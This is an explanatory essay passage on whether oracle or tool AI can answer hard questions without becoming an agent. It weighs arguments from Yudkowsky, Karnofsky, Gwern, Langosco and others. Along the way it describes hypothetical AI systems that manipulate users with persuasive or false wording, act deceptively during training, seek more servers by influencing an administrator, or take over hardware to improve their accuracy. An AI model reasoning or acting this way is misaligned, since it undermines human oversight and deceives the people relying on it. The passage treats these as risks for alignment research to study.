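# Can useful cognitive work be done without an agent? Oracles, non-agentic AI and the question of separability

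## Oracles, tools, agents and what it would mean to separate them

In AI research, an oracle is a system whose only output is answers to questions. A pocket calculator fits this description, and it is better at arithmetic than any human. AI safety researchers usually mean something much broader, a machine that accepts any question in ordinary language and gives an answer that human experts could not produce. Suppose a dangerous new virus is spreading. Someone asks such a machine for a vaccine that existing factories could make within weeks, and it prints a recipe for one that ends the epidemic. Would some part of the machine need to have goals in order to produce that recipe?

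The answer matters because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns agents. An agent here is a system that models the world, forecasts the effects of its possible outputs and chooses among them according to which effects it prefers. A capable agent whose preferences conflict with those of its users has a reason to mislead them, since it can forecast their interference. If a machine can find the vaccine without being an agent, people could have the recipe and avoid that hazard. But if finding hard answers brings goal-directed structure with it, a system that "only answers questions" may be as dangerous as any other.

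The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the name "oracle", according to the LessWrong wiki entry *Oracle AI*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), objected early on to the idea. He wrote in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that an AI that merely answers questions still needs goals "in order to decide how to think". Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, took the opposite view in a May 2012 critique of the institute, part of which appears on LessWrong as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. He complained that the institute's researchers had neglected tool AI, which computes and displays options or predictions for a person, who decides what to do. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), summarised for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), sorted advanced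 AI into "castes": oracles, tools, genies, which carry out a command and wait for the next, and sovereigns, which pursue objectives, possibly long-range ones, on their own. Bostrom held that each caste could more or less emulate the others, so the castes represent different approaches to keeping control and all have the same potential ability.

### The agent loop and what one can take out of it

Arbital's *Advanced nonagent*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, breaks a standard agent into five steps:

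1. It observes the world.
2. It builds a model of the world from its observations.
3. It uses the model to forecast the effects of the actions or policies open to it.
4. It chooses among those policies by a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is.
5. It carries out the chosen policy.

After that it observes the results, corrects its model and repeats the process. Steps 3 and 4 together make up consequentialist reasoning, which is choosing an option because of its predicted consequences. Arbital calls a cognitively powerful program that carries out only some of the five steps an "advanced nonagent" or "pseudoagent". Proposals for useful AI without an agent differ in which step they cut or change.

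Calling a system an oracle describes only its last step, which is to emit answers. The system may still do all the forecasting and choosing that an agent does. If a designer restricts an AI to a text channel and changes nothing else, the text is the AI's way of acting, its readers are part of its environment, and it still emits whatever it expects to have the best effects by its own utility function. Arbital describes a designer who misses this, treating the AI's text as mere suggestions and concluding that the loop is broken. By Grace's account, Bostrom left open whether an oracle is a tool without goals or a rational agent that can act only through its answers.

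Other writers have settled the question by definition. Arbital's *Oracle* classifies oracles as a type of genie, which pursues limited goals set by a user. Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 taxonomy, reproduced on the LessWrong wiki, divides oracles into "true" ones, which have goals, and ones that only calculate outputs from inputs, which don't count as AI because they have no goals. Karnofsky found the same approach in a much-cited 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, which defines an AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. Such a definition rules out AI without goals, but we learn nothing about the vaccine machine from it.

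Arbital's example of a real change to the loop is the planning oracle, which outputs the plan that scores highest on a given criterion, for people to carry out or not. It ranks plans by how well things would go if people followed them, without estimating whether they will. This changes step 4, the choice. Without this change, printing a plan would be an action like any other, and the system would favour plans partly for their power to get people to obey. Arbital treats it as a loose description of the whole arrangement to say that the oracle interrupts step 5 because people do the acting.

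Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent with two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a set of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool displays the calculation, including the best action, its likely intermediate outcomes, and other actions that also score well. His example was Google Maps, which scores routes by distance and likely traffic, shows the best one, and lets the driver change the settings and ask again. Karnofsky also restricted how the tool gathers data. He treated its data as fixed, or at most extended by a few safe actions settled in advance. Where more data would help, the tool displays a proposal to collect it.

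Tools and agents also differ in what they score. Google Maps scores routes. If it instead scored each image it could show by what the driver would do in response, it would be an agent, even though it would still only display images.

An imitator, a system built to produce the output a certain human would have produced, changes both forecasting and choice. It tries to match the human's output, and it forecasts consequences only where that helps it guess what the human would do. It may need such forecasts often, because people who solve hard problems imagine the results of their options and pick between them, and a faithful imitation of such a person may have to do the same.

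### Separability, and two ways for a proposal to fail

Separability is the claim that one can keep an agent's cognitive powers without having it choose outputs for the consequences it prefers. Karnofsky used the word more narrowly, to mean that programmers can make the calculation a distinct step and then choose not to write the step that executes its result. He thought this was true of practically all software of his day, and named Google Search, Siri, the chess program Rybka and IBM's quiz-playing Watson as examples. Watson could just as well list its top candidate answers with a score for each. He also had an intuition, though not a highly confident one, that intelligence inherently involves considering options and scoring them before executing any.

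Karnofsky's examples support his view for software whose steps were laid out by engineers, but they support it less for large neural networks. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers until its outputs score well, and no programmer decides how the work of forecasting, scoring and choosing is divided among those numbers. People can still withhold execution from such a network by reading its output before they act on it, but they cannot delete a line of code to ensure that it isn't picking outputs for the effects those outputs would have. He conceded that some paths to general AI might rule out a tool mode, and mentioned emulating a human mind as a "black box".

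Arbital describes two ways for a proposal to fail. One is that the parts of agency cannot be separated in practice. The article's example is a team that avoids building an explicit utility maximiser and relies instead on reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns high reward. After a huge amount of optimisation, the policies with the highest rewards turn out to model consequences internally. The system still does consequentialist reasoning, but outside the loop that the designers wrote and could watch.

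The other failure is that the removal leaves a system that is safe but useless. Arbital's example is an AI that only estimates probabilities and never searches for good policies. It manages its own thinking badly because it cannot choose its next thought by what that thought would achieve, so it either never becomes capable or loses to rivals without this limit. Arbital compares it to a rock. A less extreme example is a machine that reports whether a theorem has a proof in standard set theory. It might well be safe, but according to Arbital there is no known way to save the world with it.

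Arbital presents all of these except the theorem machine as hypothetical, so they are not evidence that separation fails. They do show how much a good proposal has to establish. Its designer would need to know how agency divides into parts, which parts cause which dangers, and which internal functions a given important task requires. Because of that last requirement, separability depends on the task. Calculators already do long division without being agents, but the question is still open for the vaccine. A designer who says "let's just build an AI that answers human questions" has not begun to answer it, because the phrase describes only the machine's output and not how the machine organises the work needed to produce it.

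### Behaviour, structure and degree

We can judge whether the vaccine machine has a goal by its behaviour or by its structure. A system has a goal in the behavioural sense if it reliably steers towards an outcome despite obstacles, whatever the mechanism inside. A thermostat meets this criterion to a very small degree, because it turns the heating on when someone opens a window in winter. A system has a goal in the structural sense if it contains a world model (an internal structure from which one can predict the effects of actions or events), forecasts what each of its outputs would cause, and chooses between them based on those forecasts. A simple thermostat does none of this. A system can also meet the structural criterion without the behavioural one. For example, a computer might run a complete planning procedure and then erase every plan.

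A system is goal-directed to the degree that it is disposed to bring about some outcome across varied circumstances. This is a stronger claim than saying that its behaviour fits a utility function. Karnofsky remarked that one could fit a utility function to the actions of Google Maps, "as to any set of actions". A falling stone can likewise be described as maximising its nearness to the ground, but it stops if a table is in the way. A route planner of the kind Karnofsky described shows little goal-directedness towards the driver's arrival. It computes a good route on request, but if the driver puts the phone away, the program does nothing to make the driver take it out again.

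*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation LawZero co-written by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats agency as entirely a matter of degree. It bases agency on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, and calls a system agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, a chess robot can move pieces, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. These authors define intelligence as the efficient acquisition and use of abilities such as learning, memory and inference.

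Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that fits the preference. A chess engine has it, since it prefers winning to losing. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, does not have it if its training rewards only assigning high probability to the correct category. The authors say the classifier does have a preference if its designers give one category double weight for no reason in the data. They apply the same reasoning to language models. A model that has learned only to match the distribution of a body of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor of that text. It can easily become goal-directed through later training on instructions, reinforcement learning, or a scaffold, which is ordinary code that decides when to call the model and what to do with its outputs.

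The authors expect that removing any one of intelligence, affordances or goal-directedness would substantially lower the risk. A highly intelligent system cannot affect the world without affordances, however strong its goals, and if it has vast affordances but no goals, it has no reason to use them in any particular direction. Their design pursues intelligence while keeping affordances and goal-directedness low.

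The scheme is useful for describing systems, but listing intelligence and goal-directedness as separate pillars does not show that they can be separated. Whether a system can have very high intelligence and low goal-directedness is still in dispute. A useful oracle must also have some affordances, because giving answers that people act on is a way of affecting the world. The lopsided classifier shows how little is needed to count as having a preference under the scheme. It leans towards one label, but nothing in it forecasts what the label will cause, so it is not an agent in the sense of the five-step loop.

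Autonomy is also distinct from goal-directedness. Grace places Bostrom's castes on two scales, goal-directedness and human oversight, and notes that a system could be low on both. Her example is an AI that continually reads scientific papers and writes accurate, engaging science books, unsupervised and without trying to bring about any particular outcome. She suspects that such "autonomous tools" are plausible only for a limited range of tasks, those where a designer can supply nearly all the direction ahead of time. For most work, she thinks, people would have to give more direction to a machine that is less self-directed.

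### Four places where an agent might be

If the vaccine recipe did depend on an agent, that agent could be in the computation of the function that turns the question into the answer. In that case, some part of the machine, while running, predicts the effects of different answers and prints the one whose effects it ranks highest. The AI with only a text channel is the clearest example.

It could instead be in the process that produced the function. Yudkowsky describes a person who, when asked the time, says "7:30" without feeling any goal at work. The reply depends on a brain that evolution shaped, a head-turning skill learned in infancy through curious crawling, and a watch bought with money. The example shows, as he intends, how much optimisation can go into a simple answer. But the watch has no goals, even though its makers did. In the extreme case, a function could be a lookup table, a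 stored list of inputs and outputs with no computation relating them, and all the intelligence would be in whatever filled in the list. The process also matters because a search that tests functions by their results may settle on one that itself reasons about results, as in Arbital's story about reinforcement learning.

Agency may also come from the people and code around the function. A driver using a map is an agent even if the map is not. In an example from *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, an AI asked to "prevent human suffering" proposes either killing all humans or curing all diseases and making everyone young and immortal. If the AI is a tool, a person reads both plans and chooses one. If a script carries out whichever plan ranks higher, the script and the planner together form an agent, even though the planner's code is unchanged.

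Finally, the agent could be something the function models. To work out whether factories can deliver a vaccine in time, the machine may have to predict what managers, regulators and customers will do. A simulated agent is one whose behaviour a predictor computes to predict it. Fornasiere and colleagues use a version of this idea to explain why language models often behave like agents when people sample text from them: the models imitate human writing, and humans are agents.

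Many disputes about oracles come from confusing a claim about one of these places with a claim about another. A common reply to Karnofsky was that people would turn tools into agents anyway, for speed or power. That may be true, but it is a claim about users, and it would hold even if the tool itself were not agentic at all. Karnofsky's Google Maps example shows that people can keep the decision to act for themselves, but it doesn't show what a far more capable route-finder would have to do internally.

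The disagreement between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky is partly of this kind. Yudkowsky argued that an answerer must hit a very small target among all possible answers, and that only a powerful optimisation process can do so. He also argued that the goal of answering must produce subgoals of choosing efficient strategies, gathering information and improving the answerer's own code. The LessWrong wiki reports this as an argument that all oracles will be agent-like, though Yudkowsky's stated conclusion was more limited. He did not deny that one could build an oracle, but wrote that it is a hard technical problem to give it the goal of answering questions as its programmers meant them and doing nothing else to the world. Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky's passage was vague and did not explain why powerful optimisation could not run in tool mode.

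Both could be right about the part they discuss. A machine might search very hard for a correct answer and be indifferent to what people do with it. As with the watch, some of the optimisation that Yudkowsky requires could also have happened earlier, in the training that shaped the machine. That leaves his claim about the computation itself, that a system which has to decide what to think about next is already choosing by consequences, whatever its output channel.

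## Does thinking well require goals about what to think?

### The 2008 argument in steps

Yudkowsky packs his argument that an oracle needs goals into a few sentences of *Dreams of Friendliness*. As numbered premises it goes like this:

1. Almost none of the ways to arrange a computer's memory produce superintelligent answers, so good answers are a narrow target.
2. Only a powerful optimisation process can hit such a narrow target.
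3. That process can't work on the final answer alone. It also has to plan what knowledge to acquire, distil what the sensors deliver, and improve the machine's own code.
4. To do this well, the machine must choose each step because it leads towards an answer.
5. Choosing steps for where they lead is pursuing a goal. The machine therefore has the goal of answering questions, and subgoals that serve it.
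6. A powerful optimisation process that does not share its users' values is dangerous, even if it only "wants" to answer questions.

The conclusion, as before, is that an oracle is hard to give the right goals, not that it is impossible.

Yudkowsky dismisses disputes over the word "goal" in premise 5, since the optimisation has to be there whatever one calls it. That is fair for the first four premises, but the step from premise 5 to premise 6 depends on what the goal is about. A goal can concern the machine's own calculations or the world outside, and only a goal about the world gives the machine a reason to interfere with people. One of Yudkowsky's examples of a badly built oracle fills the universe with tiny users who ask tiny questions. Its goal is about the world: that it contain as many answered questions as possible. A machine that only has to finish the question in front of it has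 no reason to create those users.

### What a computation is worth

Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed rational metareasoning, a theory of how a machine should direct its own thinking. The theory centers on the value of a computation, which is the expected improvement in the machine's final decision minus a penalty for the time or energy the computation uses. The machine keeps computing as long as some computation has positive value. It then acts on its current beliefs, which for an oracle means printing the answer.

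*Learning to select computations* (2017) sets this out formally. The value of a computation c in a belief state b is the expected gain in decision quality from running c and continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computations along the way. Stopping has a value of zero. If we look only one step ahead, the formula is

VOC(c, b) = E[Q(b′)] − Q(b) − cost(c)

Here Q(b) is the probability that the best answer available in belief state b is right, b′ is the belief state after the computation, and E is the expected value over the computation's possible results.

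Suppose the vaccine machine has narrowed its search to two recipes, A and B. Exactly one of them works, and the machine gives A a probability of 0.60. It could run a simulation that picks out the working recipe four times out of five, so printing the simulation's result would give the right answer with probability 0.80. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and the simulation uses resources worth 0.05. The net value of running it is 0.80 − 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.15, so the machine should run it. Another method picks out the working recipe only 65% of the time and uses resources worth 0.10. Its net value is 0.65 − 0.60 − 0.10 = −0.05, so the machine should skip it. A method that is right 55% of the time would be worth nothing even if it used no resources, because A would still be more likely to work when the method indicated B, and a computation has value here only if it might change the answer.

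The result of the simulation also affects what the machine should do next. If it favours A, the probability of A rises to about 0.86. A second, independent run could not change the answer, so the machine prints A. If it favours B, the probability of B is only about 0.73. A second run might change the answer and would raise the chance of being right to 0.80. The machine runs it because the gain of 0.07 exceeds the penalty of 0.05 for another run.

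This is the directed inquiry of Yudkowsky's fourth premise, and it is consequentialist reasoning, since the machine picks computations by their forecast results. But every result it forecasts is a change in its own beliefs. *Learning to select computations* explicitly assumes this. In its model, the states are belief states, the actions are computations, and the computations "have no external effects". So the machine can have strong preferences about which simulation to run next without having any about the state of the world, including its hospitals, governments and data centres.

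Perfect metareasoning is infeasible because choosing the best computation also takes computation, and is often harder than the original problem (Russell and Subramanian, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, 1995). But rough methods still help. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes earlier work in which "myopic" rules, which use only the immediate gain, as the formula above does, outperformed planners that did no metareasoning.

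Current language models also seem to direct their thinking imperfectly. Fan and colleagues (2026), as summarised in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026), studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. When these models had to divide a fixed budget of text among several questions, they responded only weakly to how many points each question was worth. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that such models implicitly know when to stop, but that the usual way of sampling text from them hides this. A sampling method that uses this knowledge improved accuracy and efficiency on mathematics benchmarks.

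*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) built an explicit choice of what to compute into an AI agent. At the main budget settings, this improved performance in every matched comparison across four benchmarks and three frontier models. The results support Yudkowsky's claim that better answers come from better-directed thinking, but the experiments did not test whether the direction has to come from a goal about the world.

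### Agents that choose their own data and experiments

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AIs will lose to agents because agents are worth more money and are more intelligent.

In the economic half of the essay, Gwern argues that customers would rather arrive at their destination than receive good directions to it, and that a person who approves each action slows the system down. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If human approval takes half the time of each decision in high-frequency trading, even an infinitely fast program could only double the overall speed.

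People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, sometimes mistakes as trivial as a misclick.

Gwern allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents. The essay also lists a 2019 report in which Eric Drexler argues that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. Such commercial pressure affects what people choose to build.

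The half about intelligence concerns what the vaccine machine would need in order to find the recipe. Gwern argues that the methods by which a system learns to act also help it to think, because a system can treat many parts of its own thinking and learning as actions:

- While computing an answer, a neural network can choose which parts of the input to attend to, how long to keep computing, and what to look up in an external memory.
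- During training, it can choose which examples to learn from and how strongly to adjust itself after each one.
- When it needs more data, it can request the example that would teach it most, or run an experiment.
- Another network can choose its architecture and settings.

A system that chooses its own data can need far less of it. Suppose a system has to find the dose above which a drug becomes toxic, on a scale from 0 to 1, to within 0.001. If it learns from randomly chosen doses, it needs on the order of 1,000. If it picks each dose itself, it can always test the midpoint of the remaining range, and needs only about ten. In general, the number of doses falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. Gwern cites this result, which is for a toy problem, from a 2010 survey by Settles.

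Gwern's other main example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, partly because it could explore positions that never occurred in the human games. A program trained only on human games can play very badly when an opponent tries a strategy that no competent human would use, since it has never seen the resulting positions.

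Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose only to communicate, which makes it a tool, so the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, and better wherever actions help. But this compares the best possible members of two classes, and Gwern notes that it assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. Because the proof allows for a tie, someone could accept it and still believe that agents and tools are equally intelligent. Gwern also acknowledges that more agentic designs are harder to implement, can need much more computation to train, and may use data less efficiently.

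The argument's weakness is that it counts attending to one word in a sentence, testing a dose and sending an email all as "actions". The toxic-dose example shows that choosing data can reduce the amount needed by a factor of a hundred, but the system that chooses it only follows a fixed rule of testing the midpoint. It doesn't have to forecast anything about the world or prefer one outcome to another. Gwern makes a strong case that systems learn better when something selects their data and computations, but a much weaker case that the selector must be an agent in the sense of the five-step loop. The exception is a system that runs its own experiments, which does have to act on the world to learn about it.

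### From internal decisions to external ones

Langosco (2022), in *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, describes how a machine whose only job is to predict might go from choosing computations to acting on the world. He uses "consequentialist" to mean a system that pursues its objective like a maximiser of expected utility and doesn't rule out any way of achieving it, including manipulative outputs and hacking its own hardware.

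He considers a series of problems and possible fixes. A model that maximizes its score for predicting a camera's images could do so by taking control of the camera and feeding it a blank image forever. Its designer could instead have it predict what would have happened if it had printed nothing, and limit its objective to the current prediction. The model might still affect the world in other ways, for example by changing its internal activity to hack the computer it runs on. So the designer stops trying to write a perfect objective and trains the model on past data, without acting on its outputs during training. Manipulation and hacking then never earn a reward, so one might hope the model never learns them.

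Langosco replies that a sufficiently general predictor will know that its predictions influence the future once people use it. Long before it can hack anything, it makes "thousands of decisions per second" about which inputs to attend to, which computations to prioritise, and whether to keep thinking or answer. Training has shaped those decisions to serve accuracy. If the model later becomes able to take over more hardware, he thinks it would naturally generalise by using that ability for accuracy too. He also worries that training might give the model a different objective.

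He acknowledges that a general predictor doesn't logically have to be fully consequentialist, and he says in a footnote that he isn't sure enough to claim that it will be.

His argument works best for a system with one general procedure that takes any option, forecasts its results and ranks it. Such a procedure can rank taking over a server like any other option. The argument works less well for a system whose thousands of decisions come from thousands of separately tuned parts. The numbers that direct a network's attention within a sentence may serve accuracy very well, but they can't be applied to an option like "get more servers".

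A commenter on Langosco's post objected that gradient descent, the usual training method, improves a network in small steps. The commenter argued that a half-formed consequentialist couldn't reliably tell training from real use, so it would sometimes give up accuracy to influence something, and training would then weaken the part responsible. Langosco answered that the consequentialist would predict as well as a harmless model throughout training, at first because it knew no better and later because it was being deceptive. The commenter replied that this is also true of a network that predicts well in training and shows a picture of a paperclip afterwards, so we need a reason to expect a consequentialist in particular. Langosco's reason is that hard problems select for generality. Whether training favours such systems depends on how networks develop, which a later section discusses.

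### New understanding and new agency

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher, argues that new understanding comes with agency. A program that renders a coffee cup in three dimensions contains information about the cup, but it can't use that information to pick up a cup, discuss one or learn more about them. Something has to connect the information to those abilities and extend it when a cup appears in an unfamiliar situation. This takes investigation and interpretation, which he regards as the work of an agent.

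A person who has a new idea uses it mostly through their own agency. But he argues that if a machine finds new ideas faster than any existing agent can absorb them, the ideas won't have much effect unless new agency comes with them. He also thinks a program that discovers a great deal in order to solve a hard problem will probably be able to keep discovering more. He does not claim to have shown that new understanding must change an agent's values.

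*Ah Motiva 2* (2025) asks whether a more cleanly designed mind could keep its values separate from its abilities, and answers "Maybe!" It takes the view that human values are spread throughout the mind. A friendship, for instance, consists partly of habits of attention, such as noticing the friend in the street.

This argument covers a case that the two-recipe example leaves out, since the machine in that example had a list of simulations to choose from. If a vaccine depends on concepts nobody has yet, the machine has to invent new ways of investigating, which nobody can list in advance. But the argument's notion of "agency" is loose enough to include any investigation that adapts to what it finds, and such an investigation can still aim only at better beliefs. Someone curious about ants may want only to learn about them, without wanting them to behave differently. However, some things can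 be learned only by interfering, such as what ants do when their trail is blocked.

### Subtasks and fixed rules

Another reply to Yudkowsky is that a machine without goals has no subgoals either, only subtasks. The difference shows when a step fails. Fetching a page is a subtask for a web browser, so if the server does not respond, the browser displays an error. For a person who badly needs the page, getting it is a subgoal, and they may phone the company or look for a copy elsewhere.

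The distinction is real, but a machine that gives up whenever a step fails won't solve hard problems. If one simulation crashes, the vaccine machine has to try another. It is then steering towards an answer despite obstacles, which means it has a goal in the behavioural sense. Its designers can still allow it to try only other computations, so this reply depends on whether a preference over computations stays separate from preferences over the world.

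Designers can also direct inquiry by fixed rules, as in the toxic-dose search. Russell and Subramanian mention policies that limit how far ahead chess programs look, which work well in practice even though they only approximate ideal metareasoning. Their own proposal, bounded optimality, is to find the program that would perform best on a given machine in a given environment. Much of the optimisation then happens during design, and the program itself may be simple. Designers can also put the decision in a separate component. *MetaCtrl* (2026) uses a controller outside the reasoning model to judge whether further reasoning is worth the computation it takes. Fornasiere and colleagues likewise have a separate component, the Explainer, direct inquiry, which a later section examines.

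Fixed rules work less well in unfamiliar situations. Benson-Tilsen compares this to a parliament that cannot understand a powerful new technology, perhaps even a new way of thinking, and loses control to whoever can use it. A rule for directing inquiry has the same problem if the machine discovers a method the rule doesn't cover. The designer can make the rule more general, for example "take whichever step most improves the answer", but that is the metareasoning rule again, and its safety depends on what the machine is allowed to count as a step.

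### When computing power becomes something the machine can change

Preferences over computations stop being separate from preferences over the world when a machine represents its accuracy or computing resources as facts in the world that it can change. The rule it used to pick the best simulation will then also rank ways of changing those facts.

Suppose the vaccine machine deducts 0.05 for each simulation because it has only a few servers, and its model now includes that reason. It predicts that a message to an administrator would get it more servers and reduce the deduction to 0.01. It also deducts 0.50 for sending the message and waiting. The message would save 0.04 per simulation, so the machine shouldn't send it for one simulation but should for thirteen, where the saving is 0.52. The rule is the same as before, but one of the options is now an attempt to influence a person. Having the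 machine consider only the current question wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because a single hard question might take millions of simulations.

Gwern quotes a more extreme version from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which software that plans its own search for a solution might plan to begin by acquiring more computing power and eliminating anyone who could interrupt it.

Accuracy works the same way. In the two-recipe example, no simulation can change which recipe works, so the machine can only become more accurate by finding out which one does. Langosco's camera predictor, by contrast, can make its prediction come true by controlling the camera.

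The danger discussed here comes from effects that help determine what a machine chooses to do. A machine can know about its hardware without seeking more of it. It could correctly answer a question about how much faster it would run with twice as many servers, without using that forecast to choose its next step. It can also have side effects that play no part in its choices. Yudkowsky points out in *Dreams of Friendliness* that a spinning hard drive exerts a tiny gravitational pull on objects outside the computer, so no machine can obey a rule against having any effects. But a machine that runs a simulation to compare two recipes doesn't choose the simulation because of that pull.

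This line is easy to cross in practice. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which applies metareasoning to AI agents that operate graphical software, notes that not all of the agents' "computations" are internal. An agent may have to interact with the environment to get an observation, and a single tool may both return information and carry out actions. The same would be true of a vaccine machine with a web browser or a robotic laboratory.

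A machine that reasons across many domains would also have more ways to connect its calculations to the outside world. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* gives the example of a person who chooses a chess move to win a game, and so win a tournament and use the prize money to rent a car to fetch milk. A machine running a slow simulation could similarly reason its way to the person who controls the computing budget.

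Designers can try to keep the separation by letting the machine choose only among computations without external effects, and by setting a fixed penalty for computing that its choices can't change. The machine could then direct its own thinking within those limits. But it would lose the advantage of running its own experiments, so people would have to decide which experiments to run and give it the results.

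## Searching for plans without carrying them out

A machine that only performs internal computations can still search for plans about the outside world. If asked how to end an epidemic, it might forecast the results of thousands of ways to organise factories, clinical trials and quarantines, then print the plan with the best forecast. Karnofsky thought people could benefit from such a search while keeping the decision to act for themselves. Yudkowsky came to argue that a strong enough search is dangerous no matter who acts on its results.

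### Google Maps as a model for a general planner

Karnofsky proposed in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* that a general AI could work like Google Maps. Such a tool would have no wants, and he called it a category error to say it had any. This distinguishes it from an agent locked in a box or an AI carefully designed to want to be helpful. The tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no reason to trick anyone about its results.

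He also expected that people could inspect the tool's reasoning and use the tool to test an agent's utility function before building the agent. The proposal could even allow self-improvement, since a tool could improve itself for a fixed number of rounds and then stop, leaving a better tool.

Yudkowsky replied the same year that the proposal leaves the difficult parts unexplained. A general version of Google Maps would have to understand what the user wants, model the world, find good plans without examining every possible one, and explain its choice. The real Google Maps needs only simple versions of these abilities, because roads form a known network and drivers mostly want to arrive soon.

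The planner also needs a criterion for "best", and for most important goals nobody knows how to write one. A commenter on Karnofsky's objection joked about a tool whose utility function comes from the words "peace on earth". The tool displays its top plan and prompts the user to press Enter, and two years later there is peace, but only crickets are left alive.

Finding good plans is a separate difficulty, which Yudkowsky illustrated with the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can work out exactly where a sequence of moves leads and how long it is, but that doesn't tell them how to find a short solution. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. People had to study the puzzle's structure, invent a new method and run it on a cluster of computers, because their innate planning abilities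 were not enough. To outdo humanity on such problems, a planner would have to do original research of this kind. Even then it would rarely find the best plan, so its answer would depend both on the criterion and on which plans its search finds easily.

Then there is the explanation. If a player asks the chess program Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner prints a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to confirm even that the protein folds as predicted. (Whether people could check an answer big enough to save the world is a question for a later section.)

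A designer might therefore require explanations that people can understand. But the planner then needs a criterion for choosing between explanations. If it ranks them by the outcomes they lead to, it may give a false explanation that steers people towards a good result. Yudkowsky borrowed another example from a reader, in which the machine is rewarded for accurate predictions. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine answers that he will soon die whatever he does. He despairs and kills himself, which makes the prediction correct and gets rid of the disease at no expense.

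Karnofsky answered that ordinary software development has repeatedly coped with programs that don't "think" as their users do. Yudkowsky objected that Google Maps is far too simple to support the comparison. He pointed to the program that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and a person would find it much harder to work out why it made a particular prediction. Large neural networks are more like that program than like a route planner, which weakens Karnofsky's hope for transparent reasoning.

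None of these difficulties makes the planner an agent. Yudkowsky left open whether such a planner might be the best design, and argued that building one safely would take the same expertise as building a safe agent.

### Two ways to score a plan

The patient's example depends on what exactly the machine forecasts. Another commenter on Karnofsky's objection noticed that a planner could predict what happens if people carry out a plan, or what happens if the machine prints it. Arbital expresses the difference in two formulas. A planning oracle prints the plan with the highest value of

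E[U | do(plan), humans obey]

whereas an agent whose only action is to print a plan chooses the one with the highest value of

E[U | do(plan)]

Here U is the utility of the outcome, E is again the expected value, and "do(plan)" means that the machine prints that plan. We call the planning oracle's number the "if-followed score" and the agent's number the "if-printed score".

Suppose there are two plans for ending the epidemic. Plan A is demanding, so people will follow it with probability only 0.3, but if they do, it succeeds with probability 0.9. Plan B is easier, so people will follow it with probability 0.9, and if they do, it succeeds with probability 0.6. Success is worth 1, and a plan that people ignore is worth 0. A plan's if-printed score is the chance that people follow it multiplied by the chance that it then succeeds.

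| Plan | Chance of success if people follow it | Chance that people follow it | If-followed score | If-printed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| A, worded to frighten | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

The planning oracle ranks plans by their if-followed scores, so it prefers A (0.9) to B (0.6). The agent uses the if-printed scores and prefers B (0.54) to A (0.27). In the last row, plan A has a new, alarming introduction that raises the chance of obedience to 0.8. The plan itself is unchanged, so its if-followed score stays at 0.9, but its if-printed score rises to 0.72, which puts it ahead of B. Persuasive wording therefore raises a plan's score only under the agent's ranking, and it raises it by the same amount even if the introduction is false.

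The designer of a planning oracle has to make it suppose that people will follow a plan without treating their obedience as evidence about the circumstances. Suppose people would follow a certain plan only if the health service were already working well, which has a probability of 0.5. The plan succeeds with probability 0.9 if the service is working well and 0.1 if it isn't. If the machine treats obedience as evidence, it infers that the service is working well and gives the plan a score of 0.9. If it supposes obedience without making that inference, the score is 0.5. A machine that made the inference would favour plans that people follow only when conditions are good. It could then gain from its choice of wording after all, by putting people off whenever conditions are bad.

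A reader of Yudkowsky's reply suggested a way to remove the machine's reason to manipulate its user. The machine would replace the user in its model with a similar user who always does as instructed, find the instructions that work best for that imaginary user, and print them for the real one. This wouldn't fix a bad goal, however. If the goal were to make the user happy, the machine would openly tell him to take drugs instead of tricking him into it.

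### Yudkowsky's claim about the structure of planning

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, discussed the subject in a series of online conversations. Ngo suggested that AI would be less dangerous when "solving intellectual problems" than when "achieving outcomes in the world". Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has effects in the world, whatever its programmers call the problem in their code comments.

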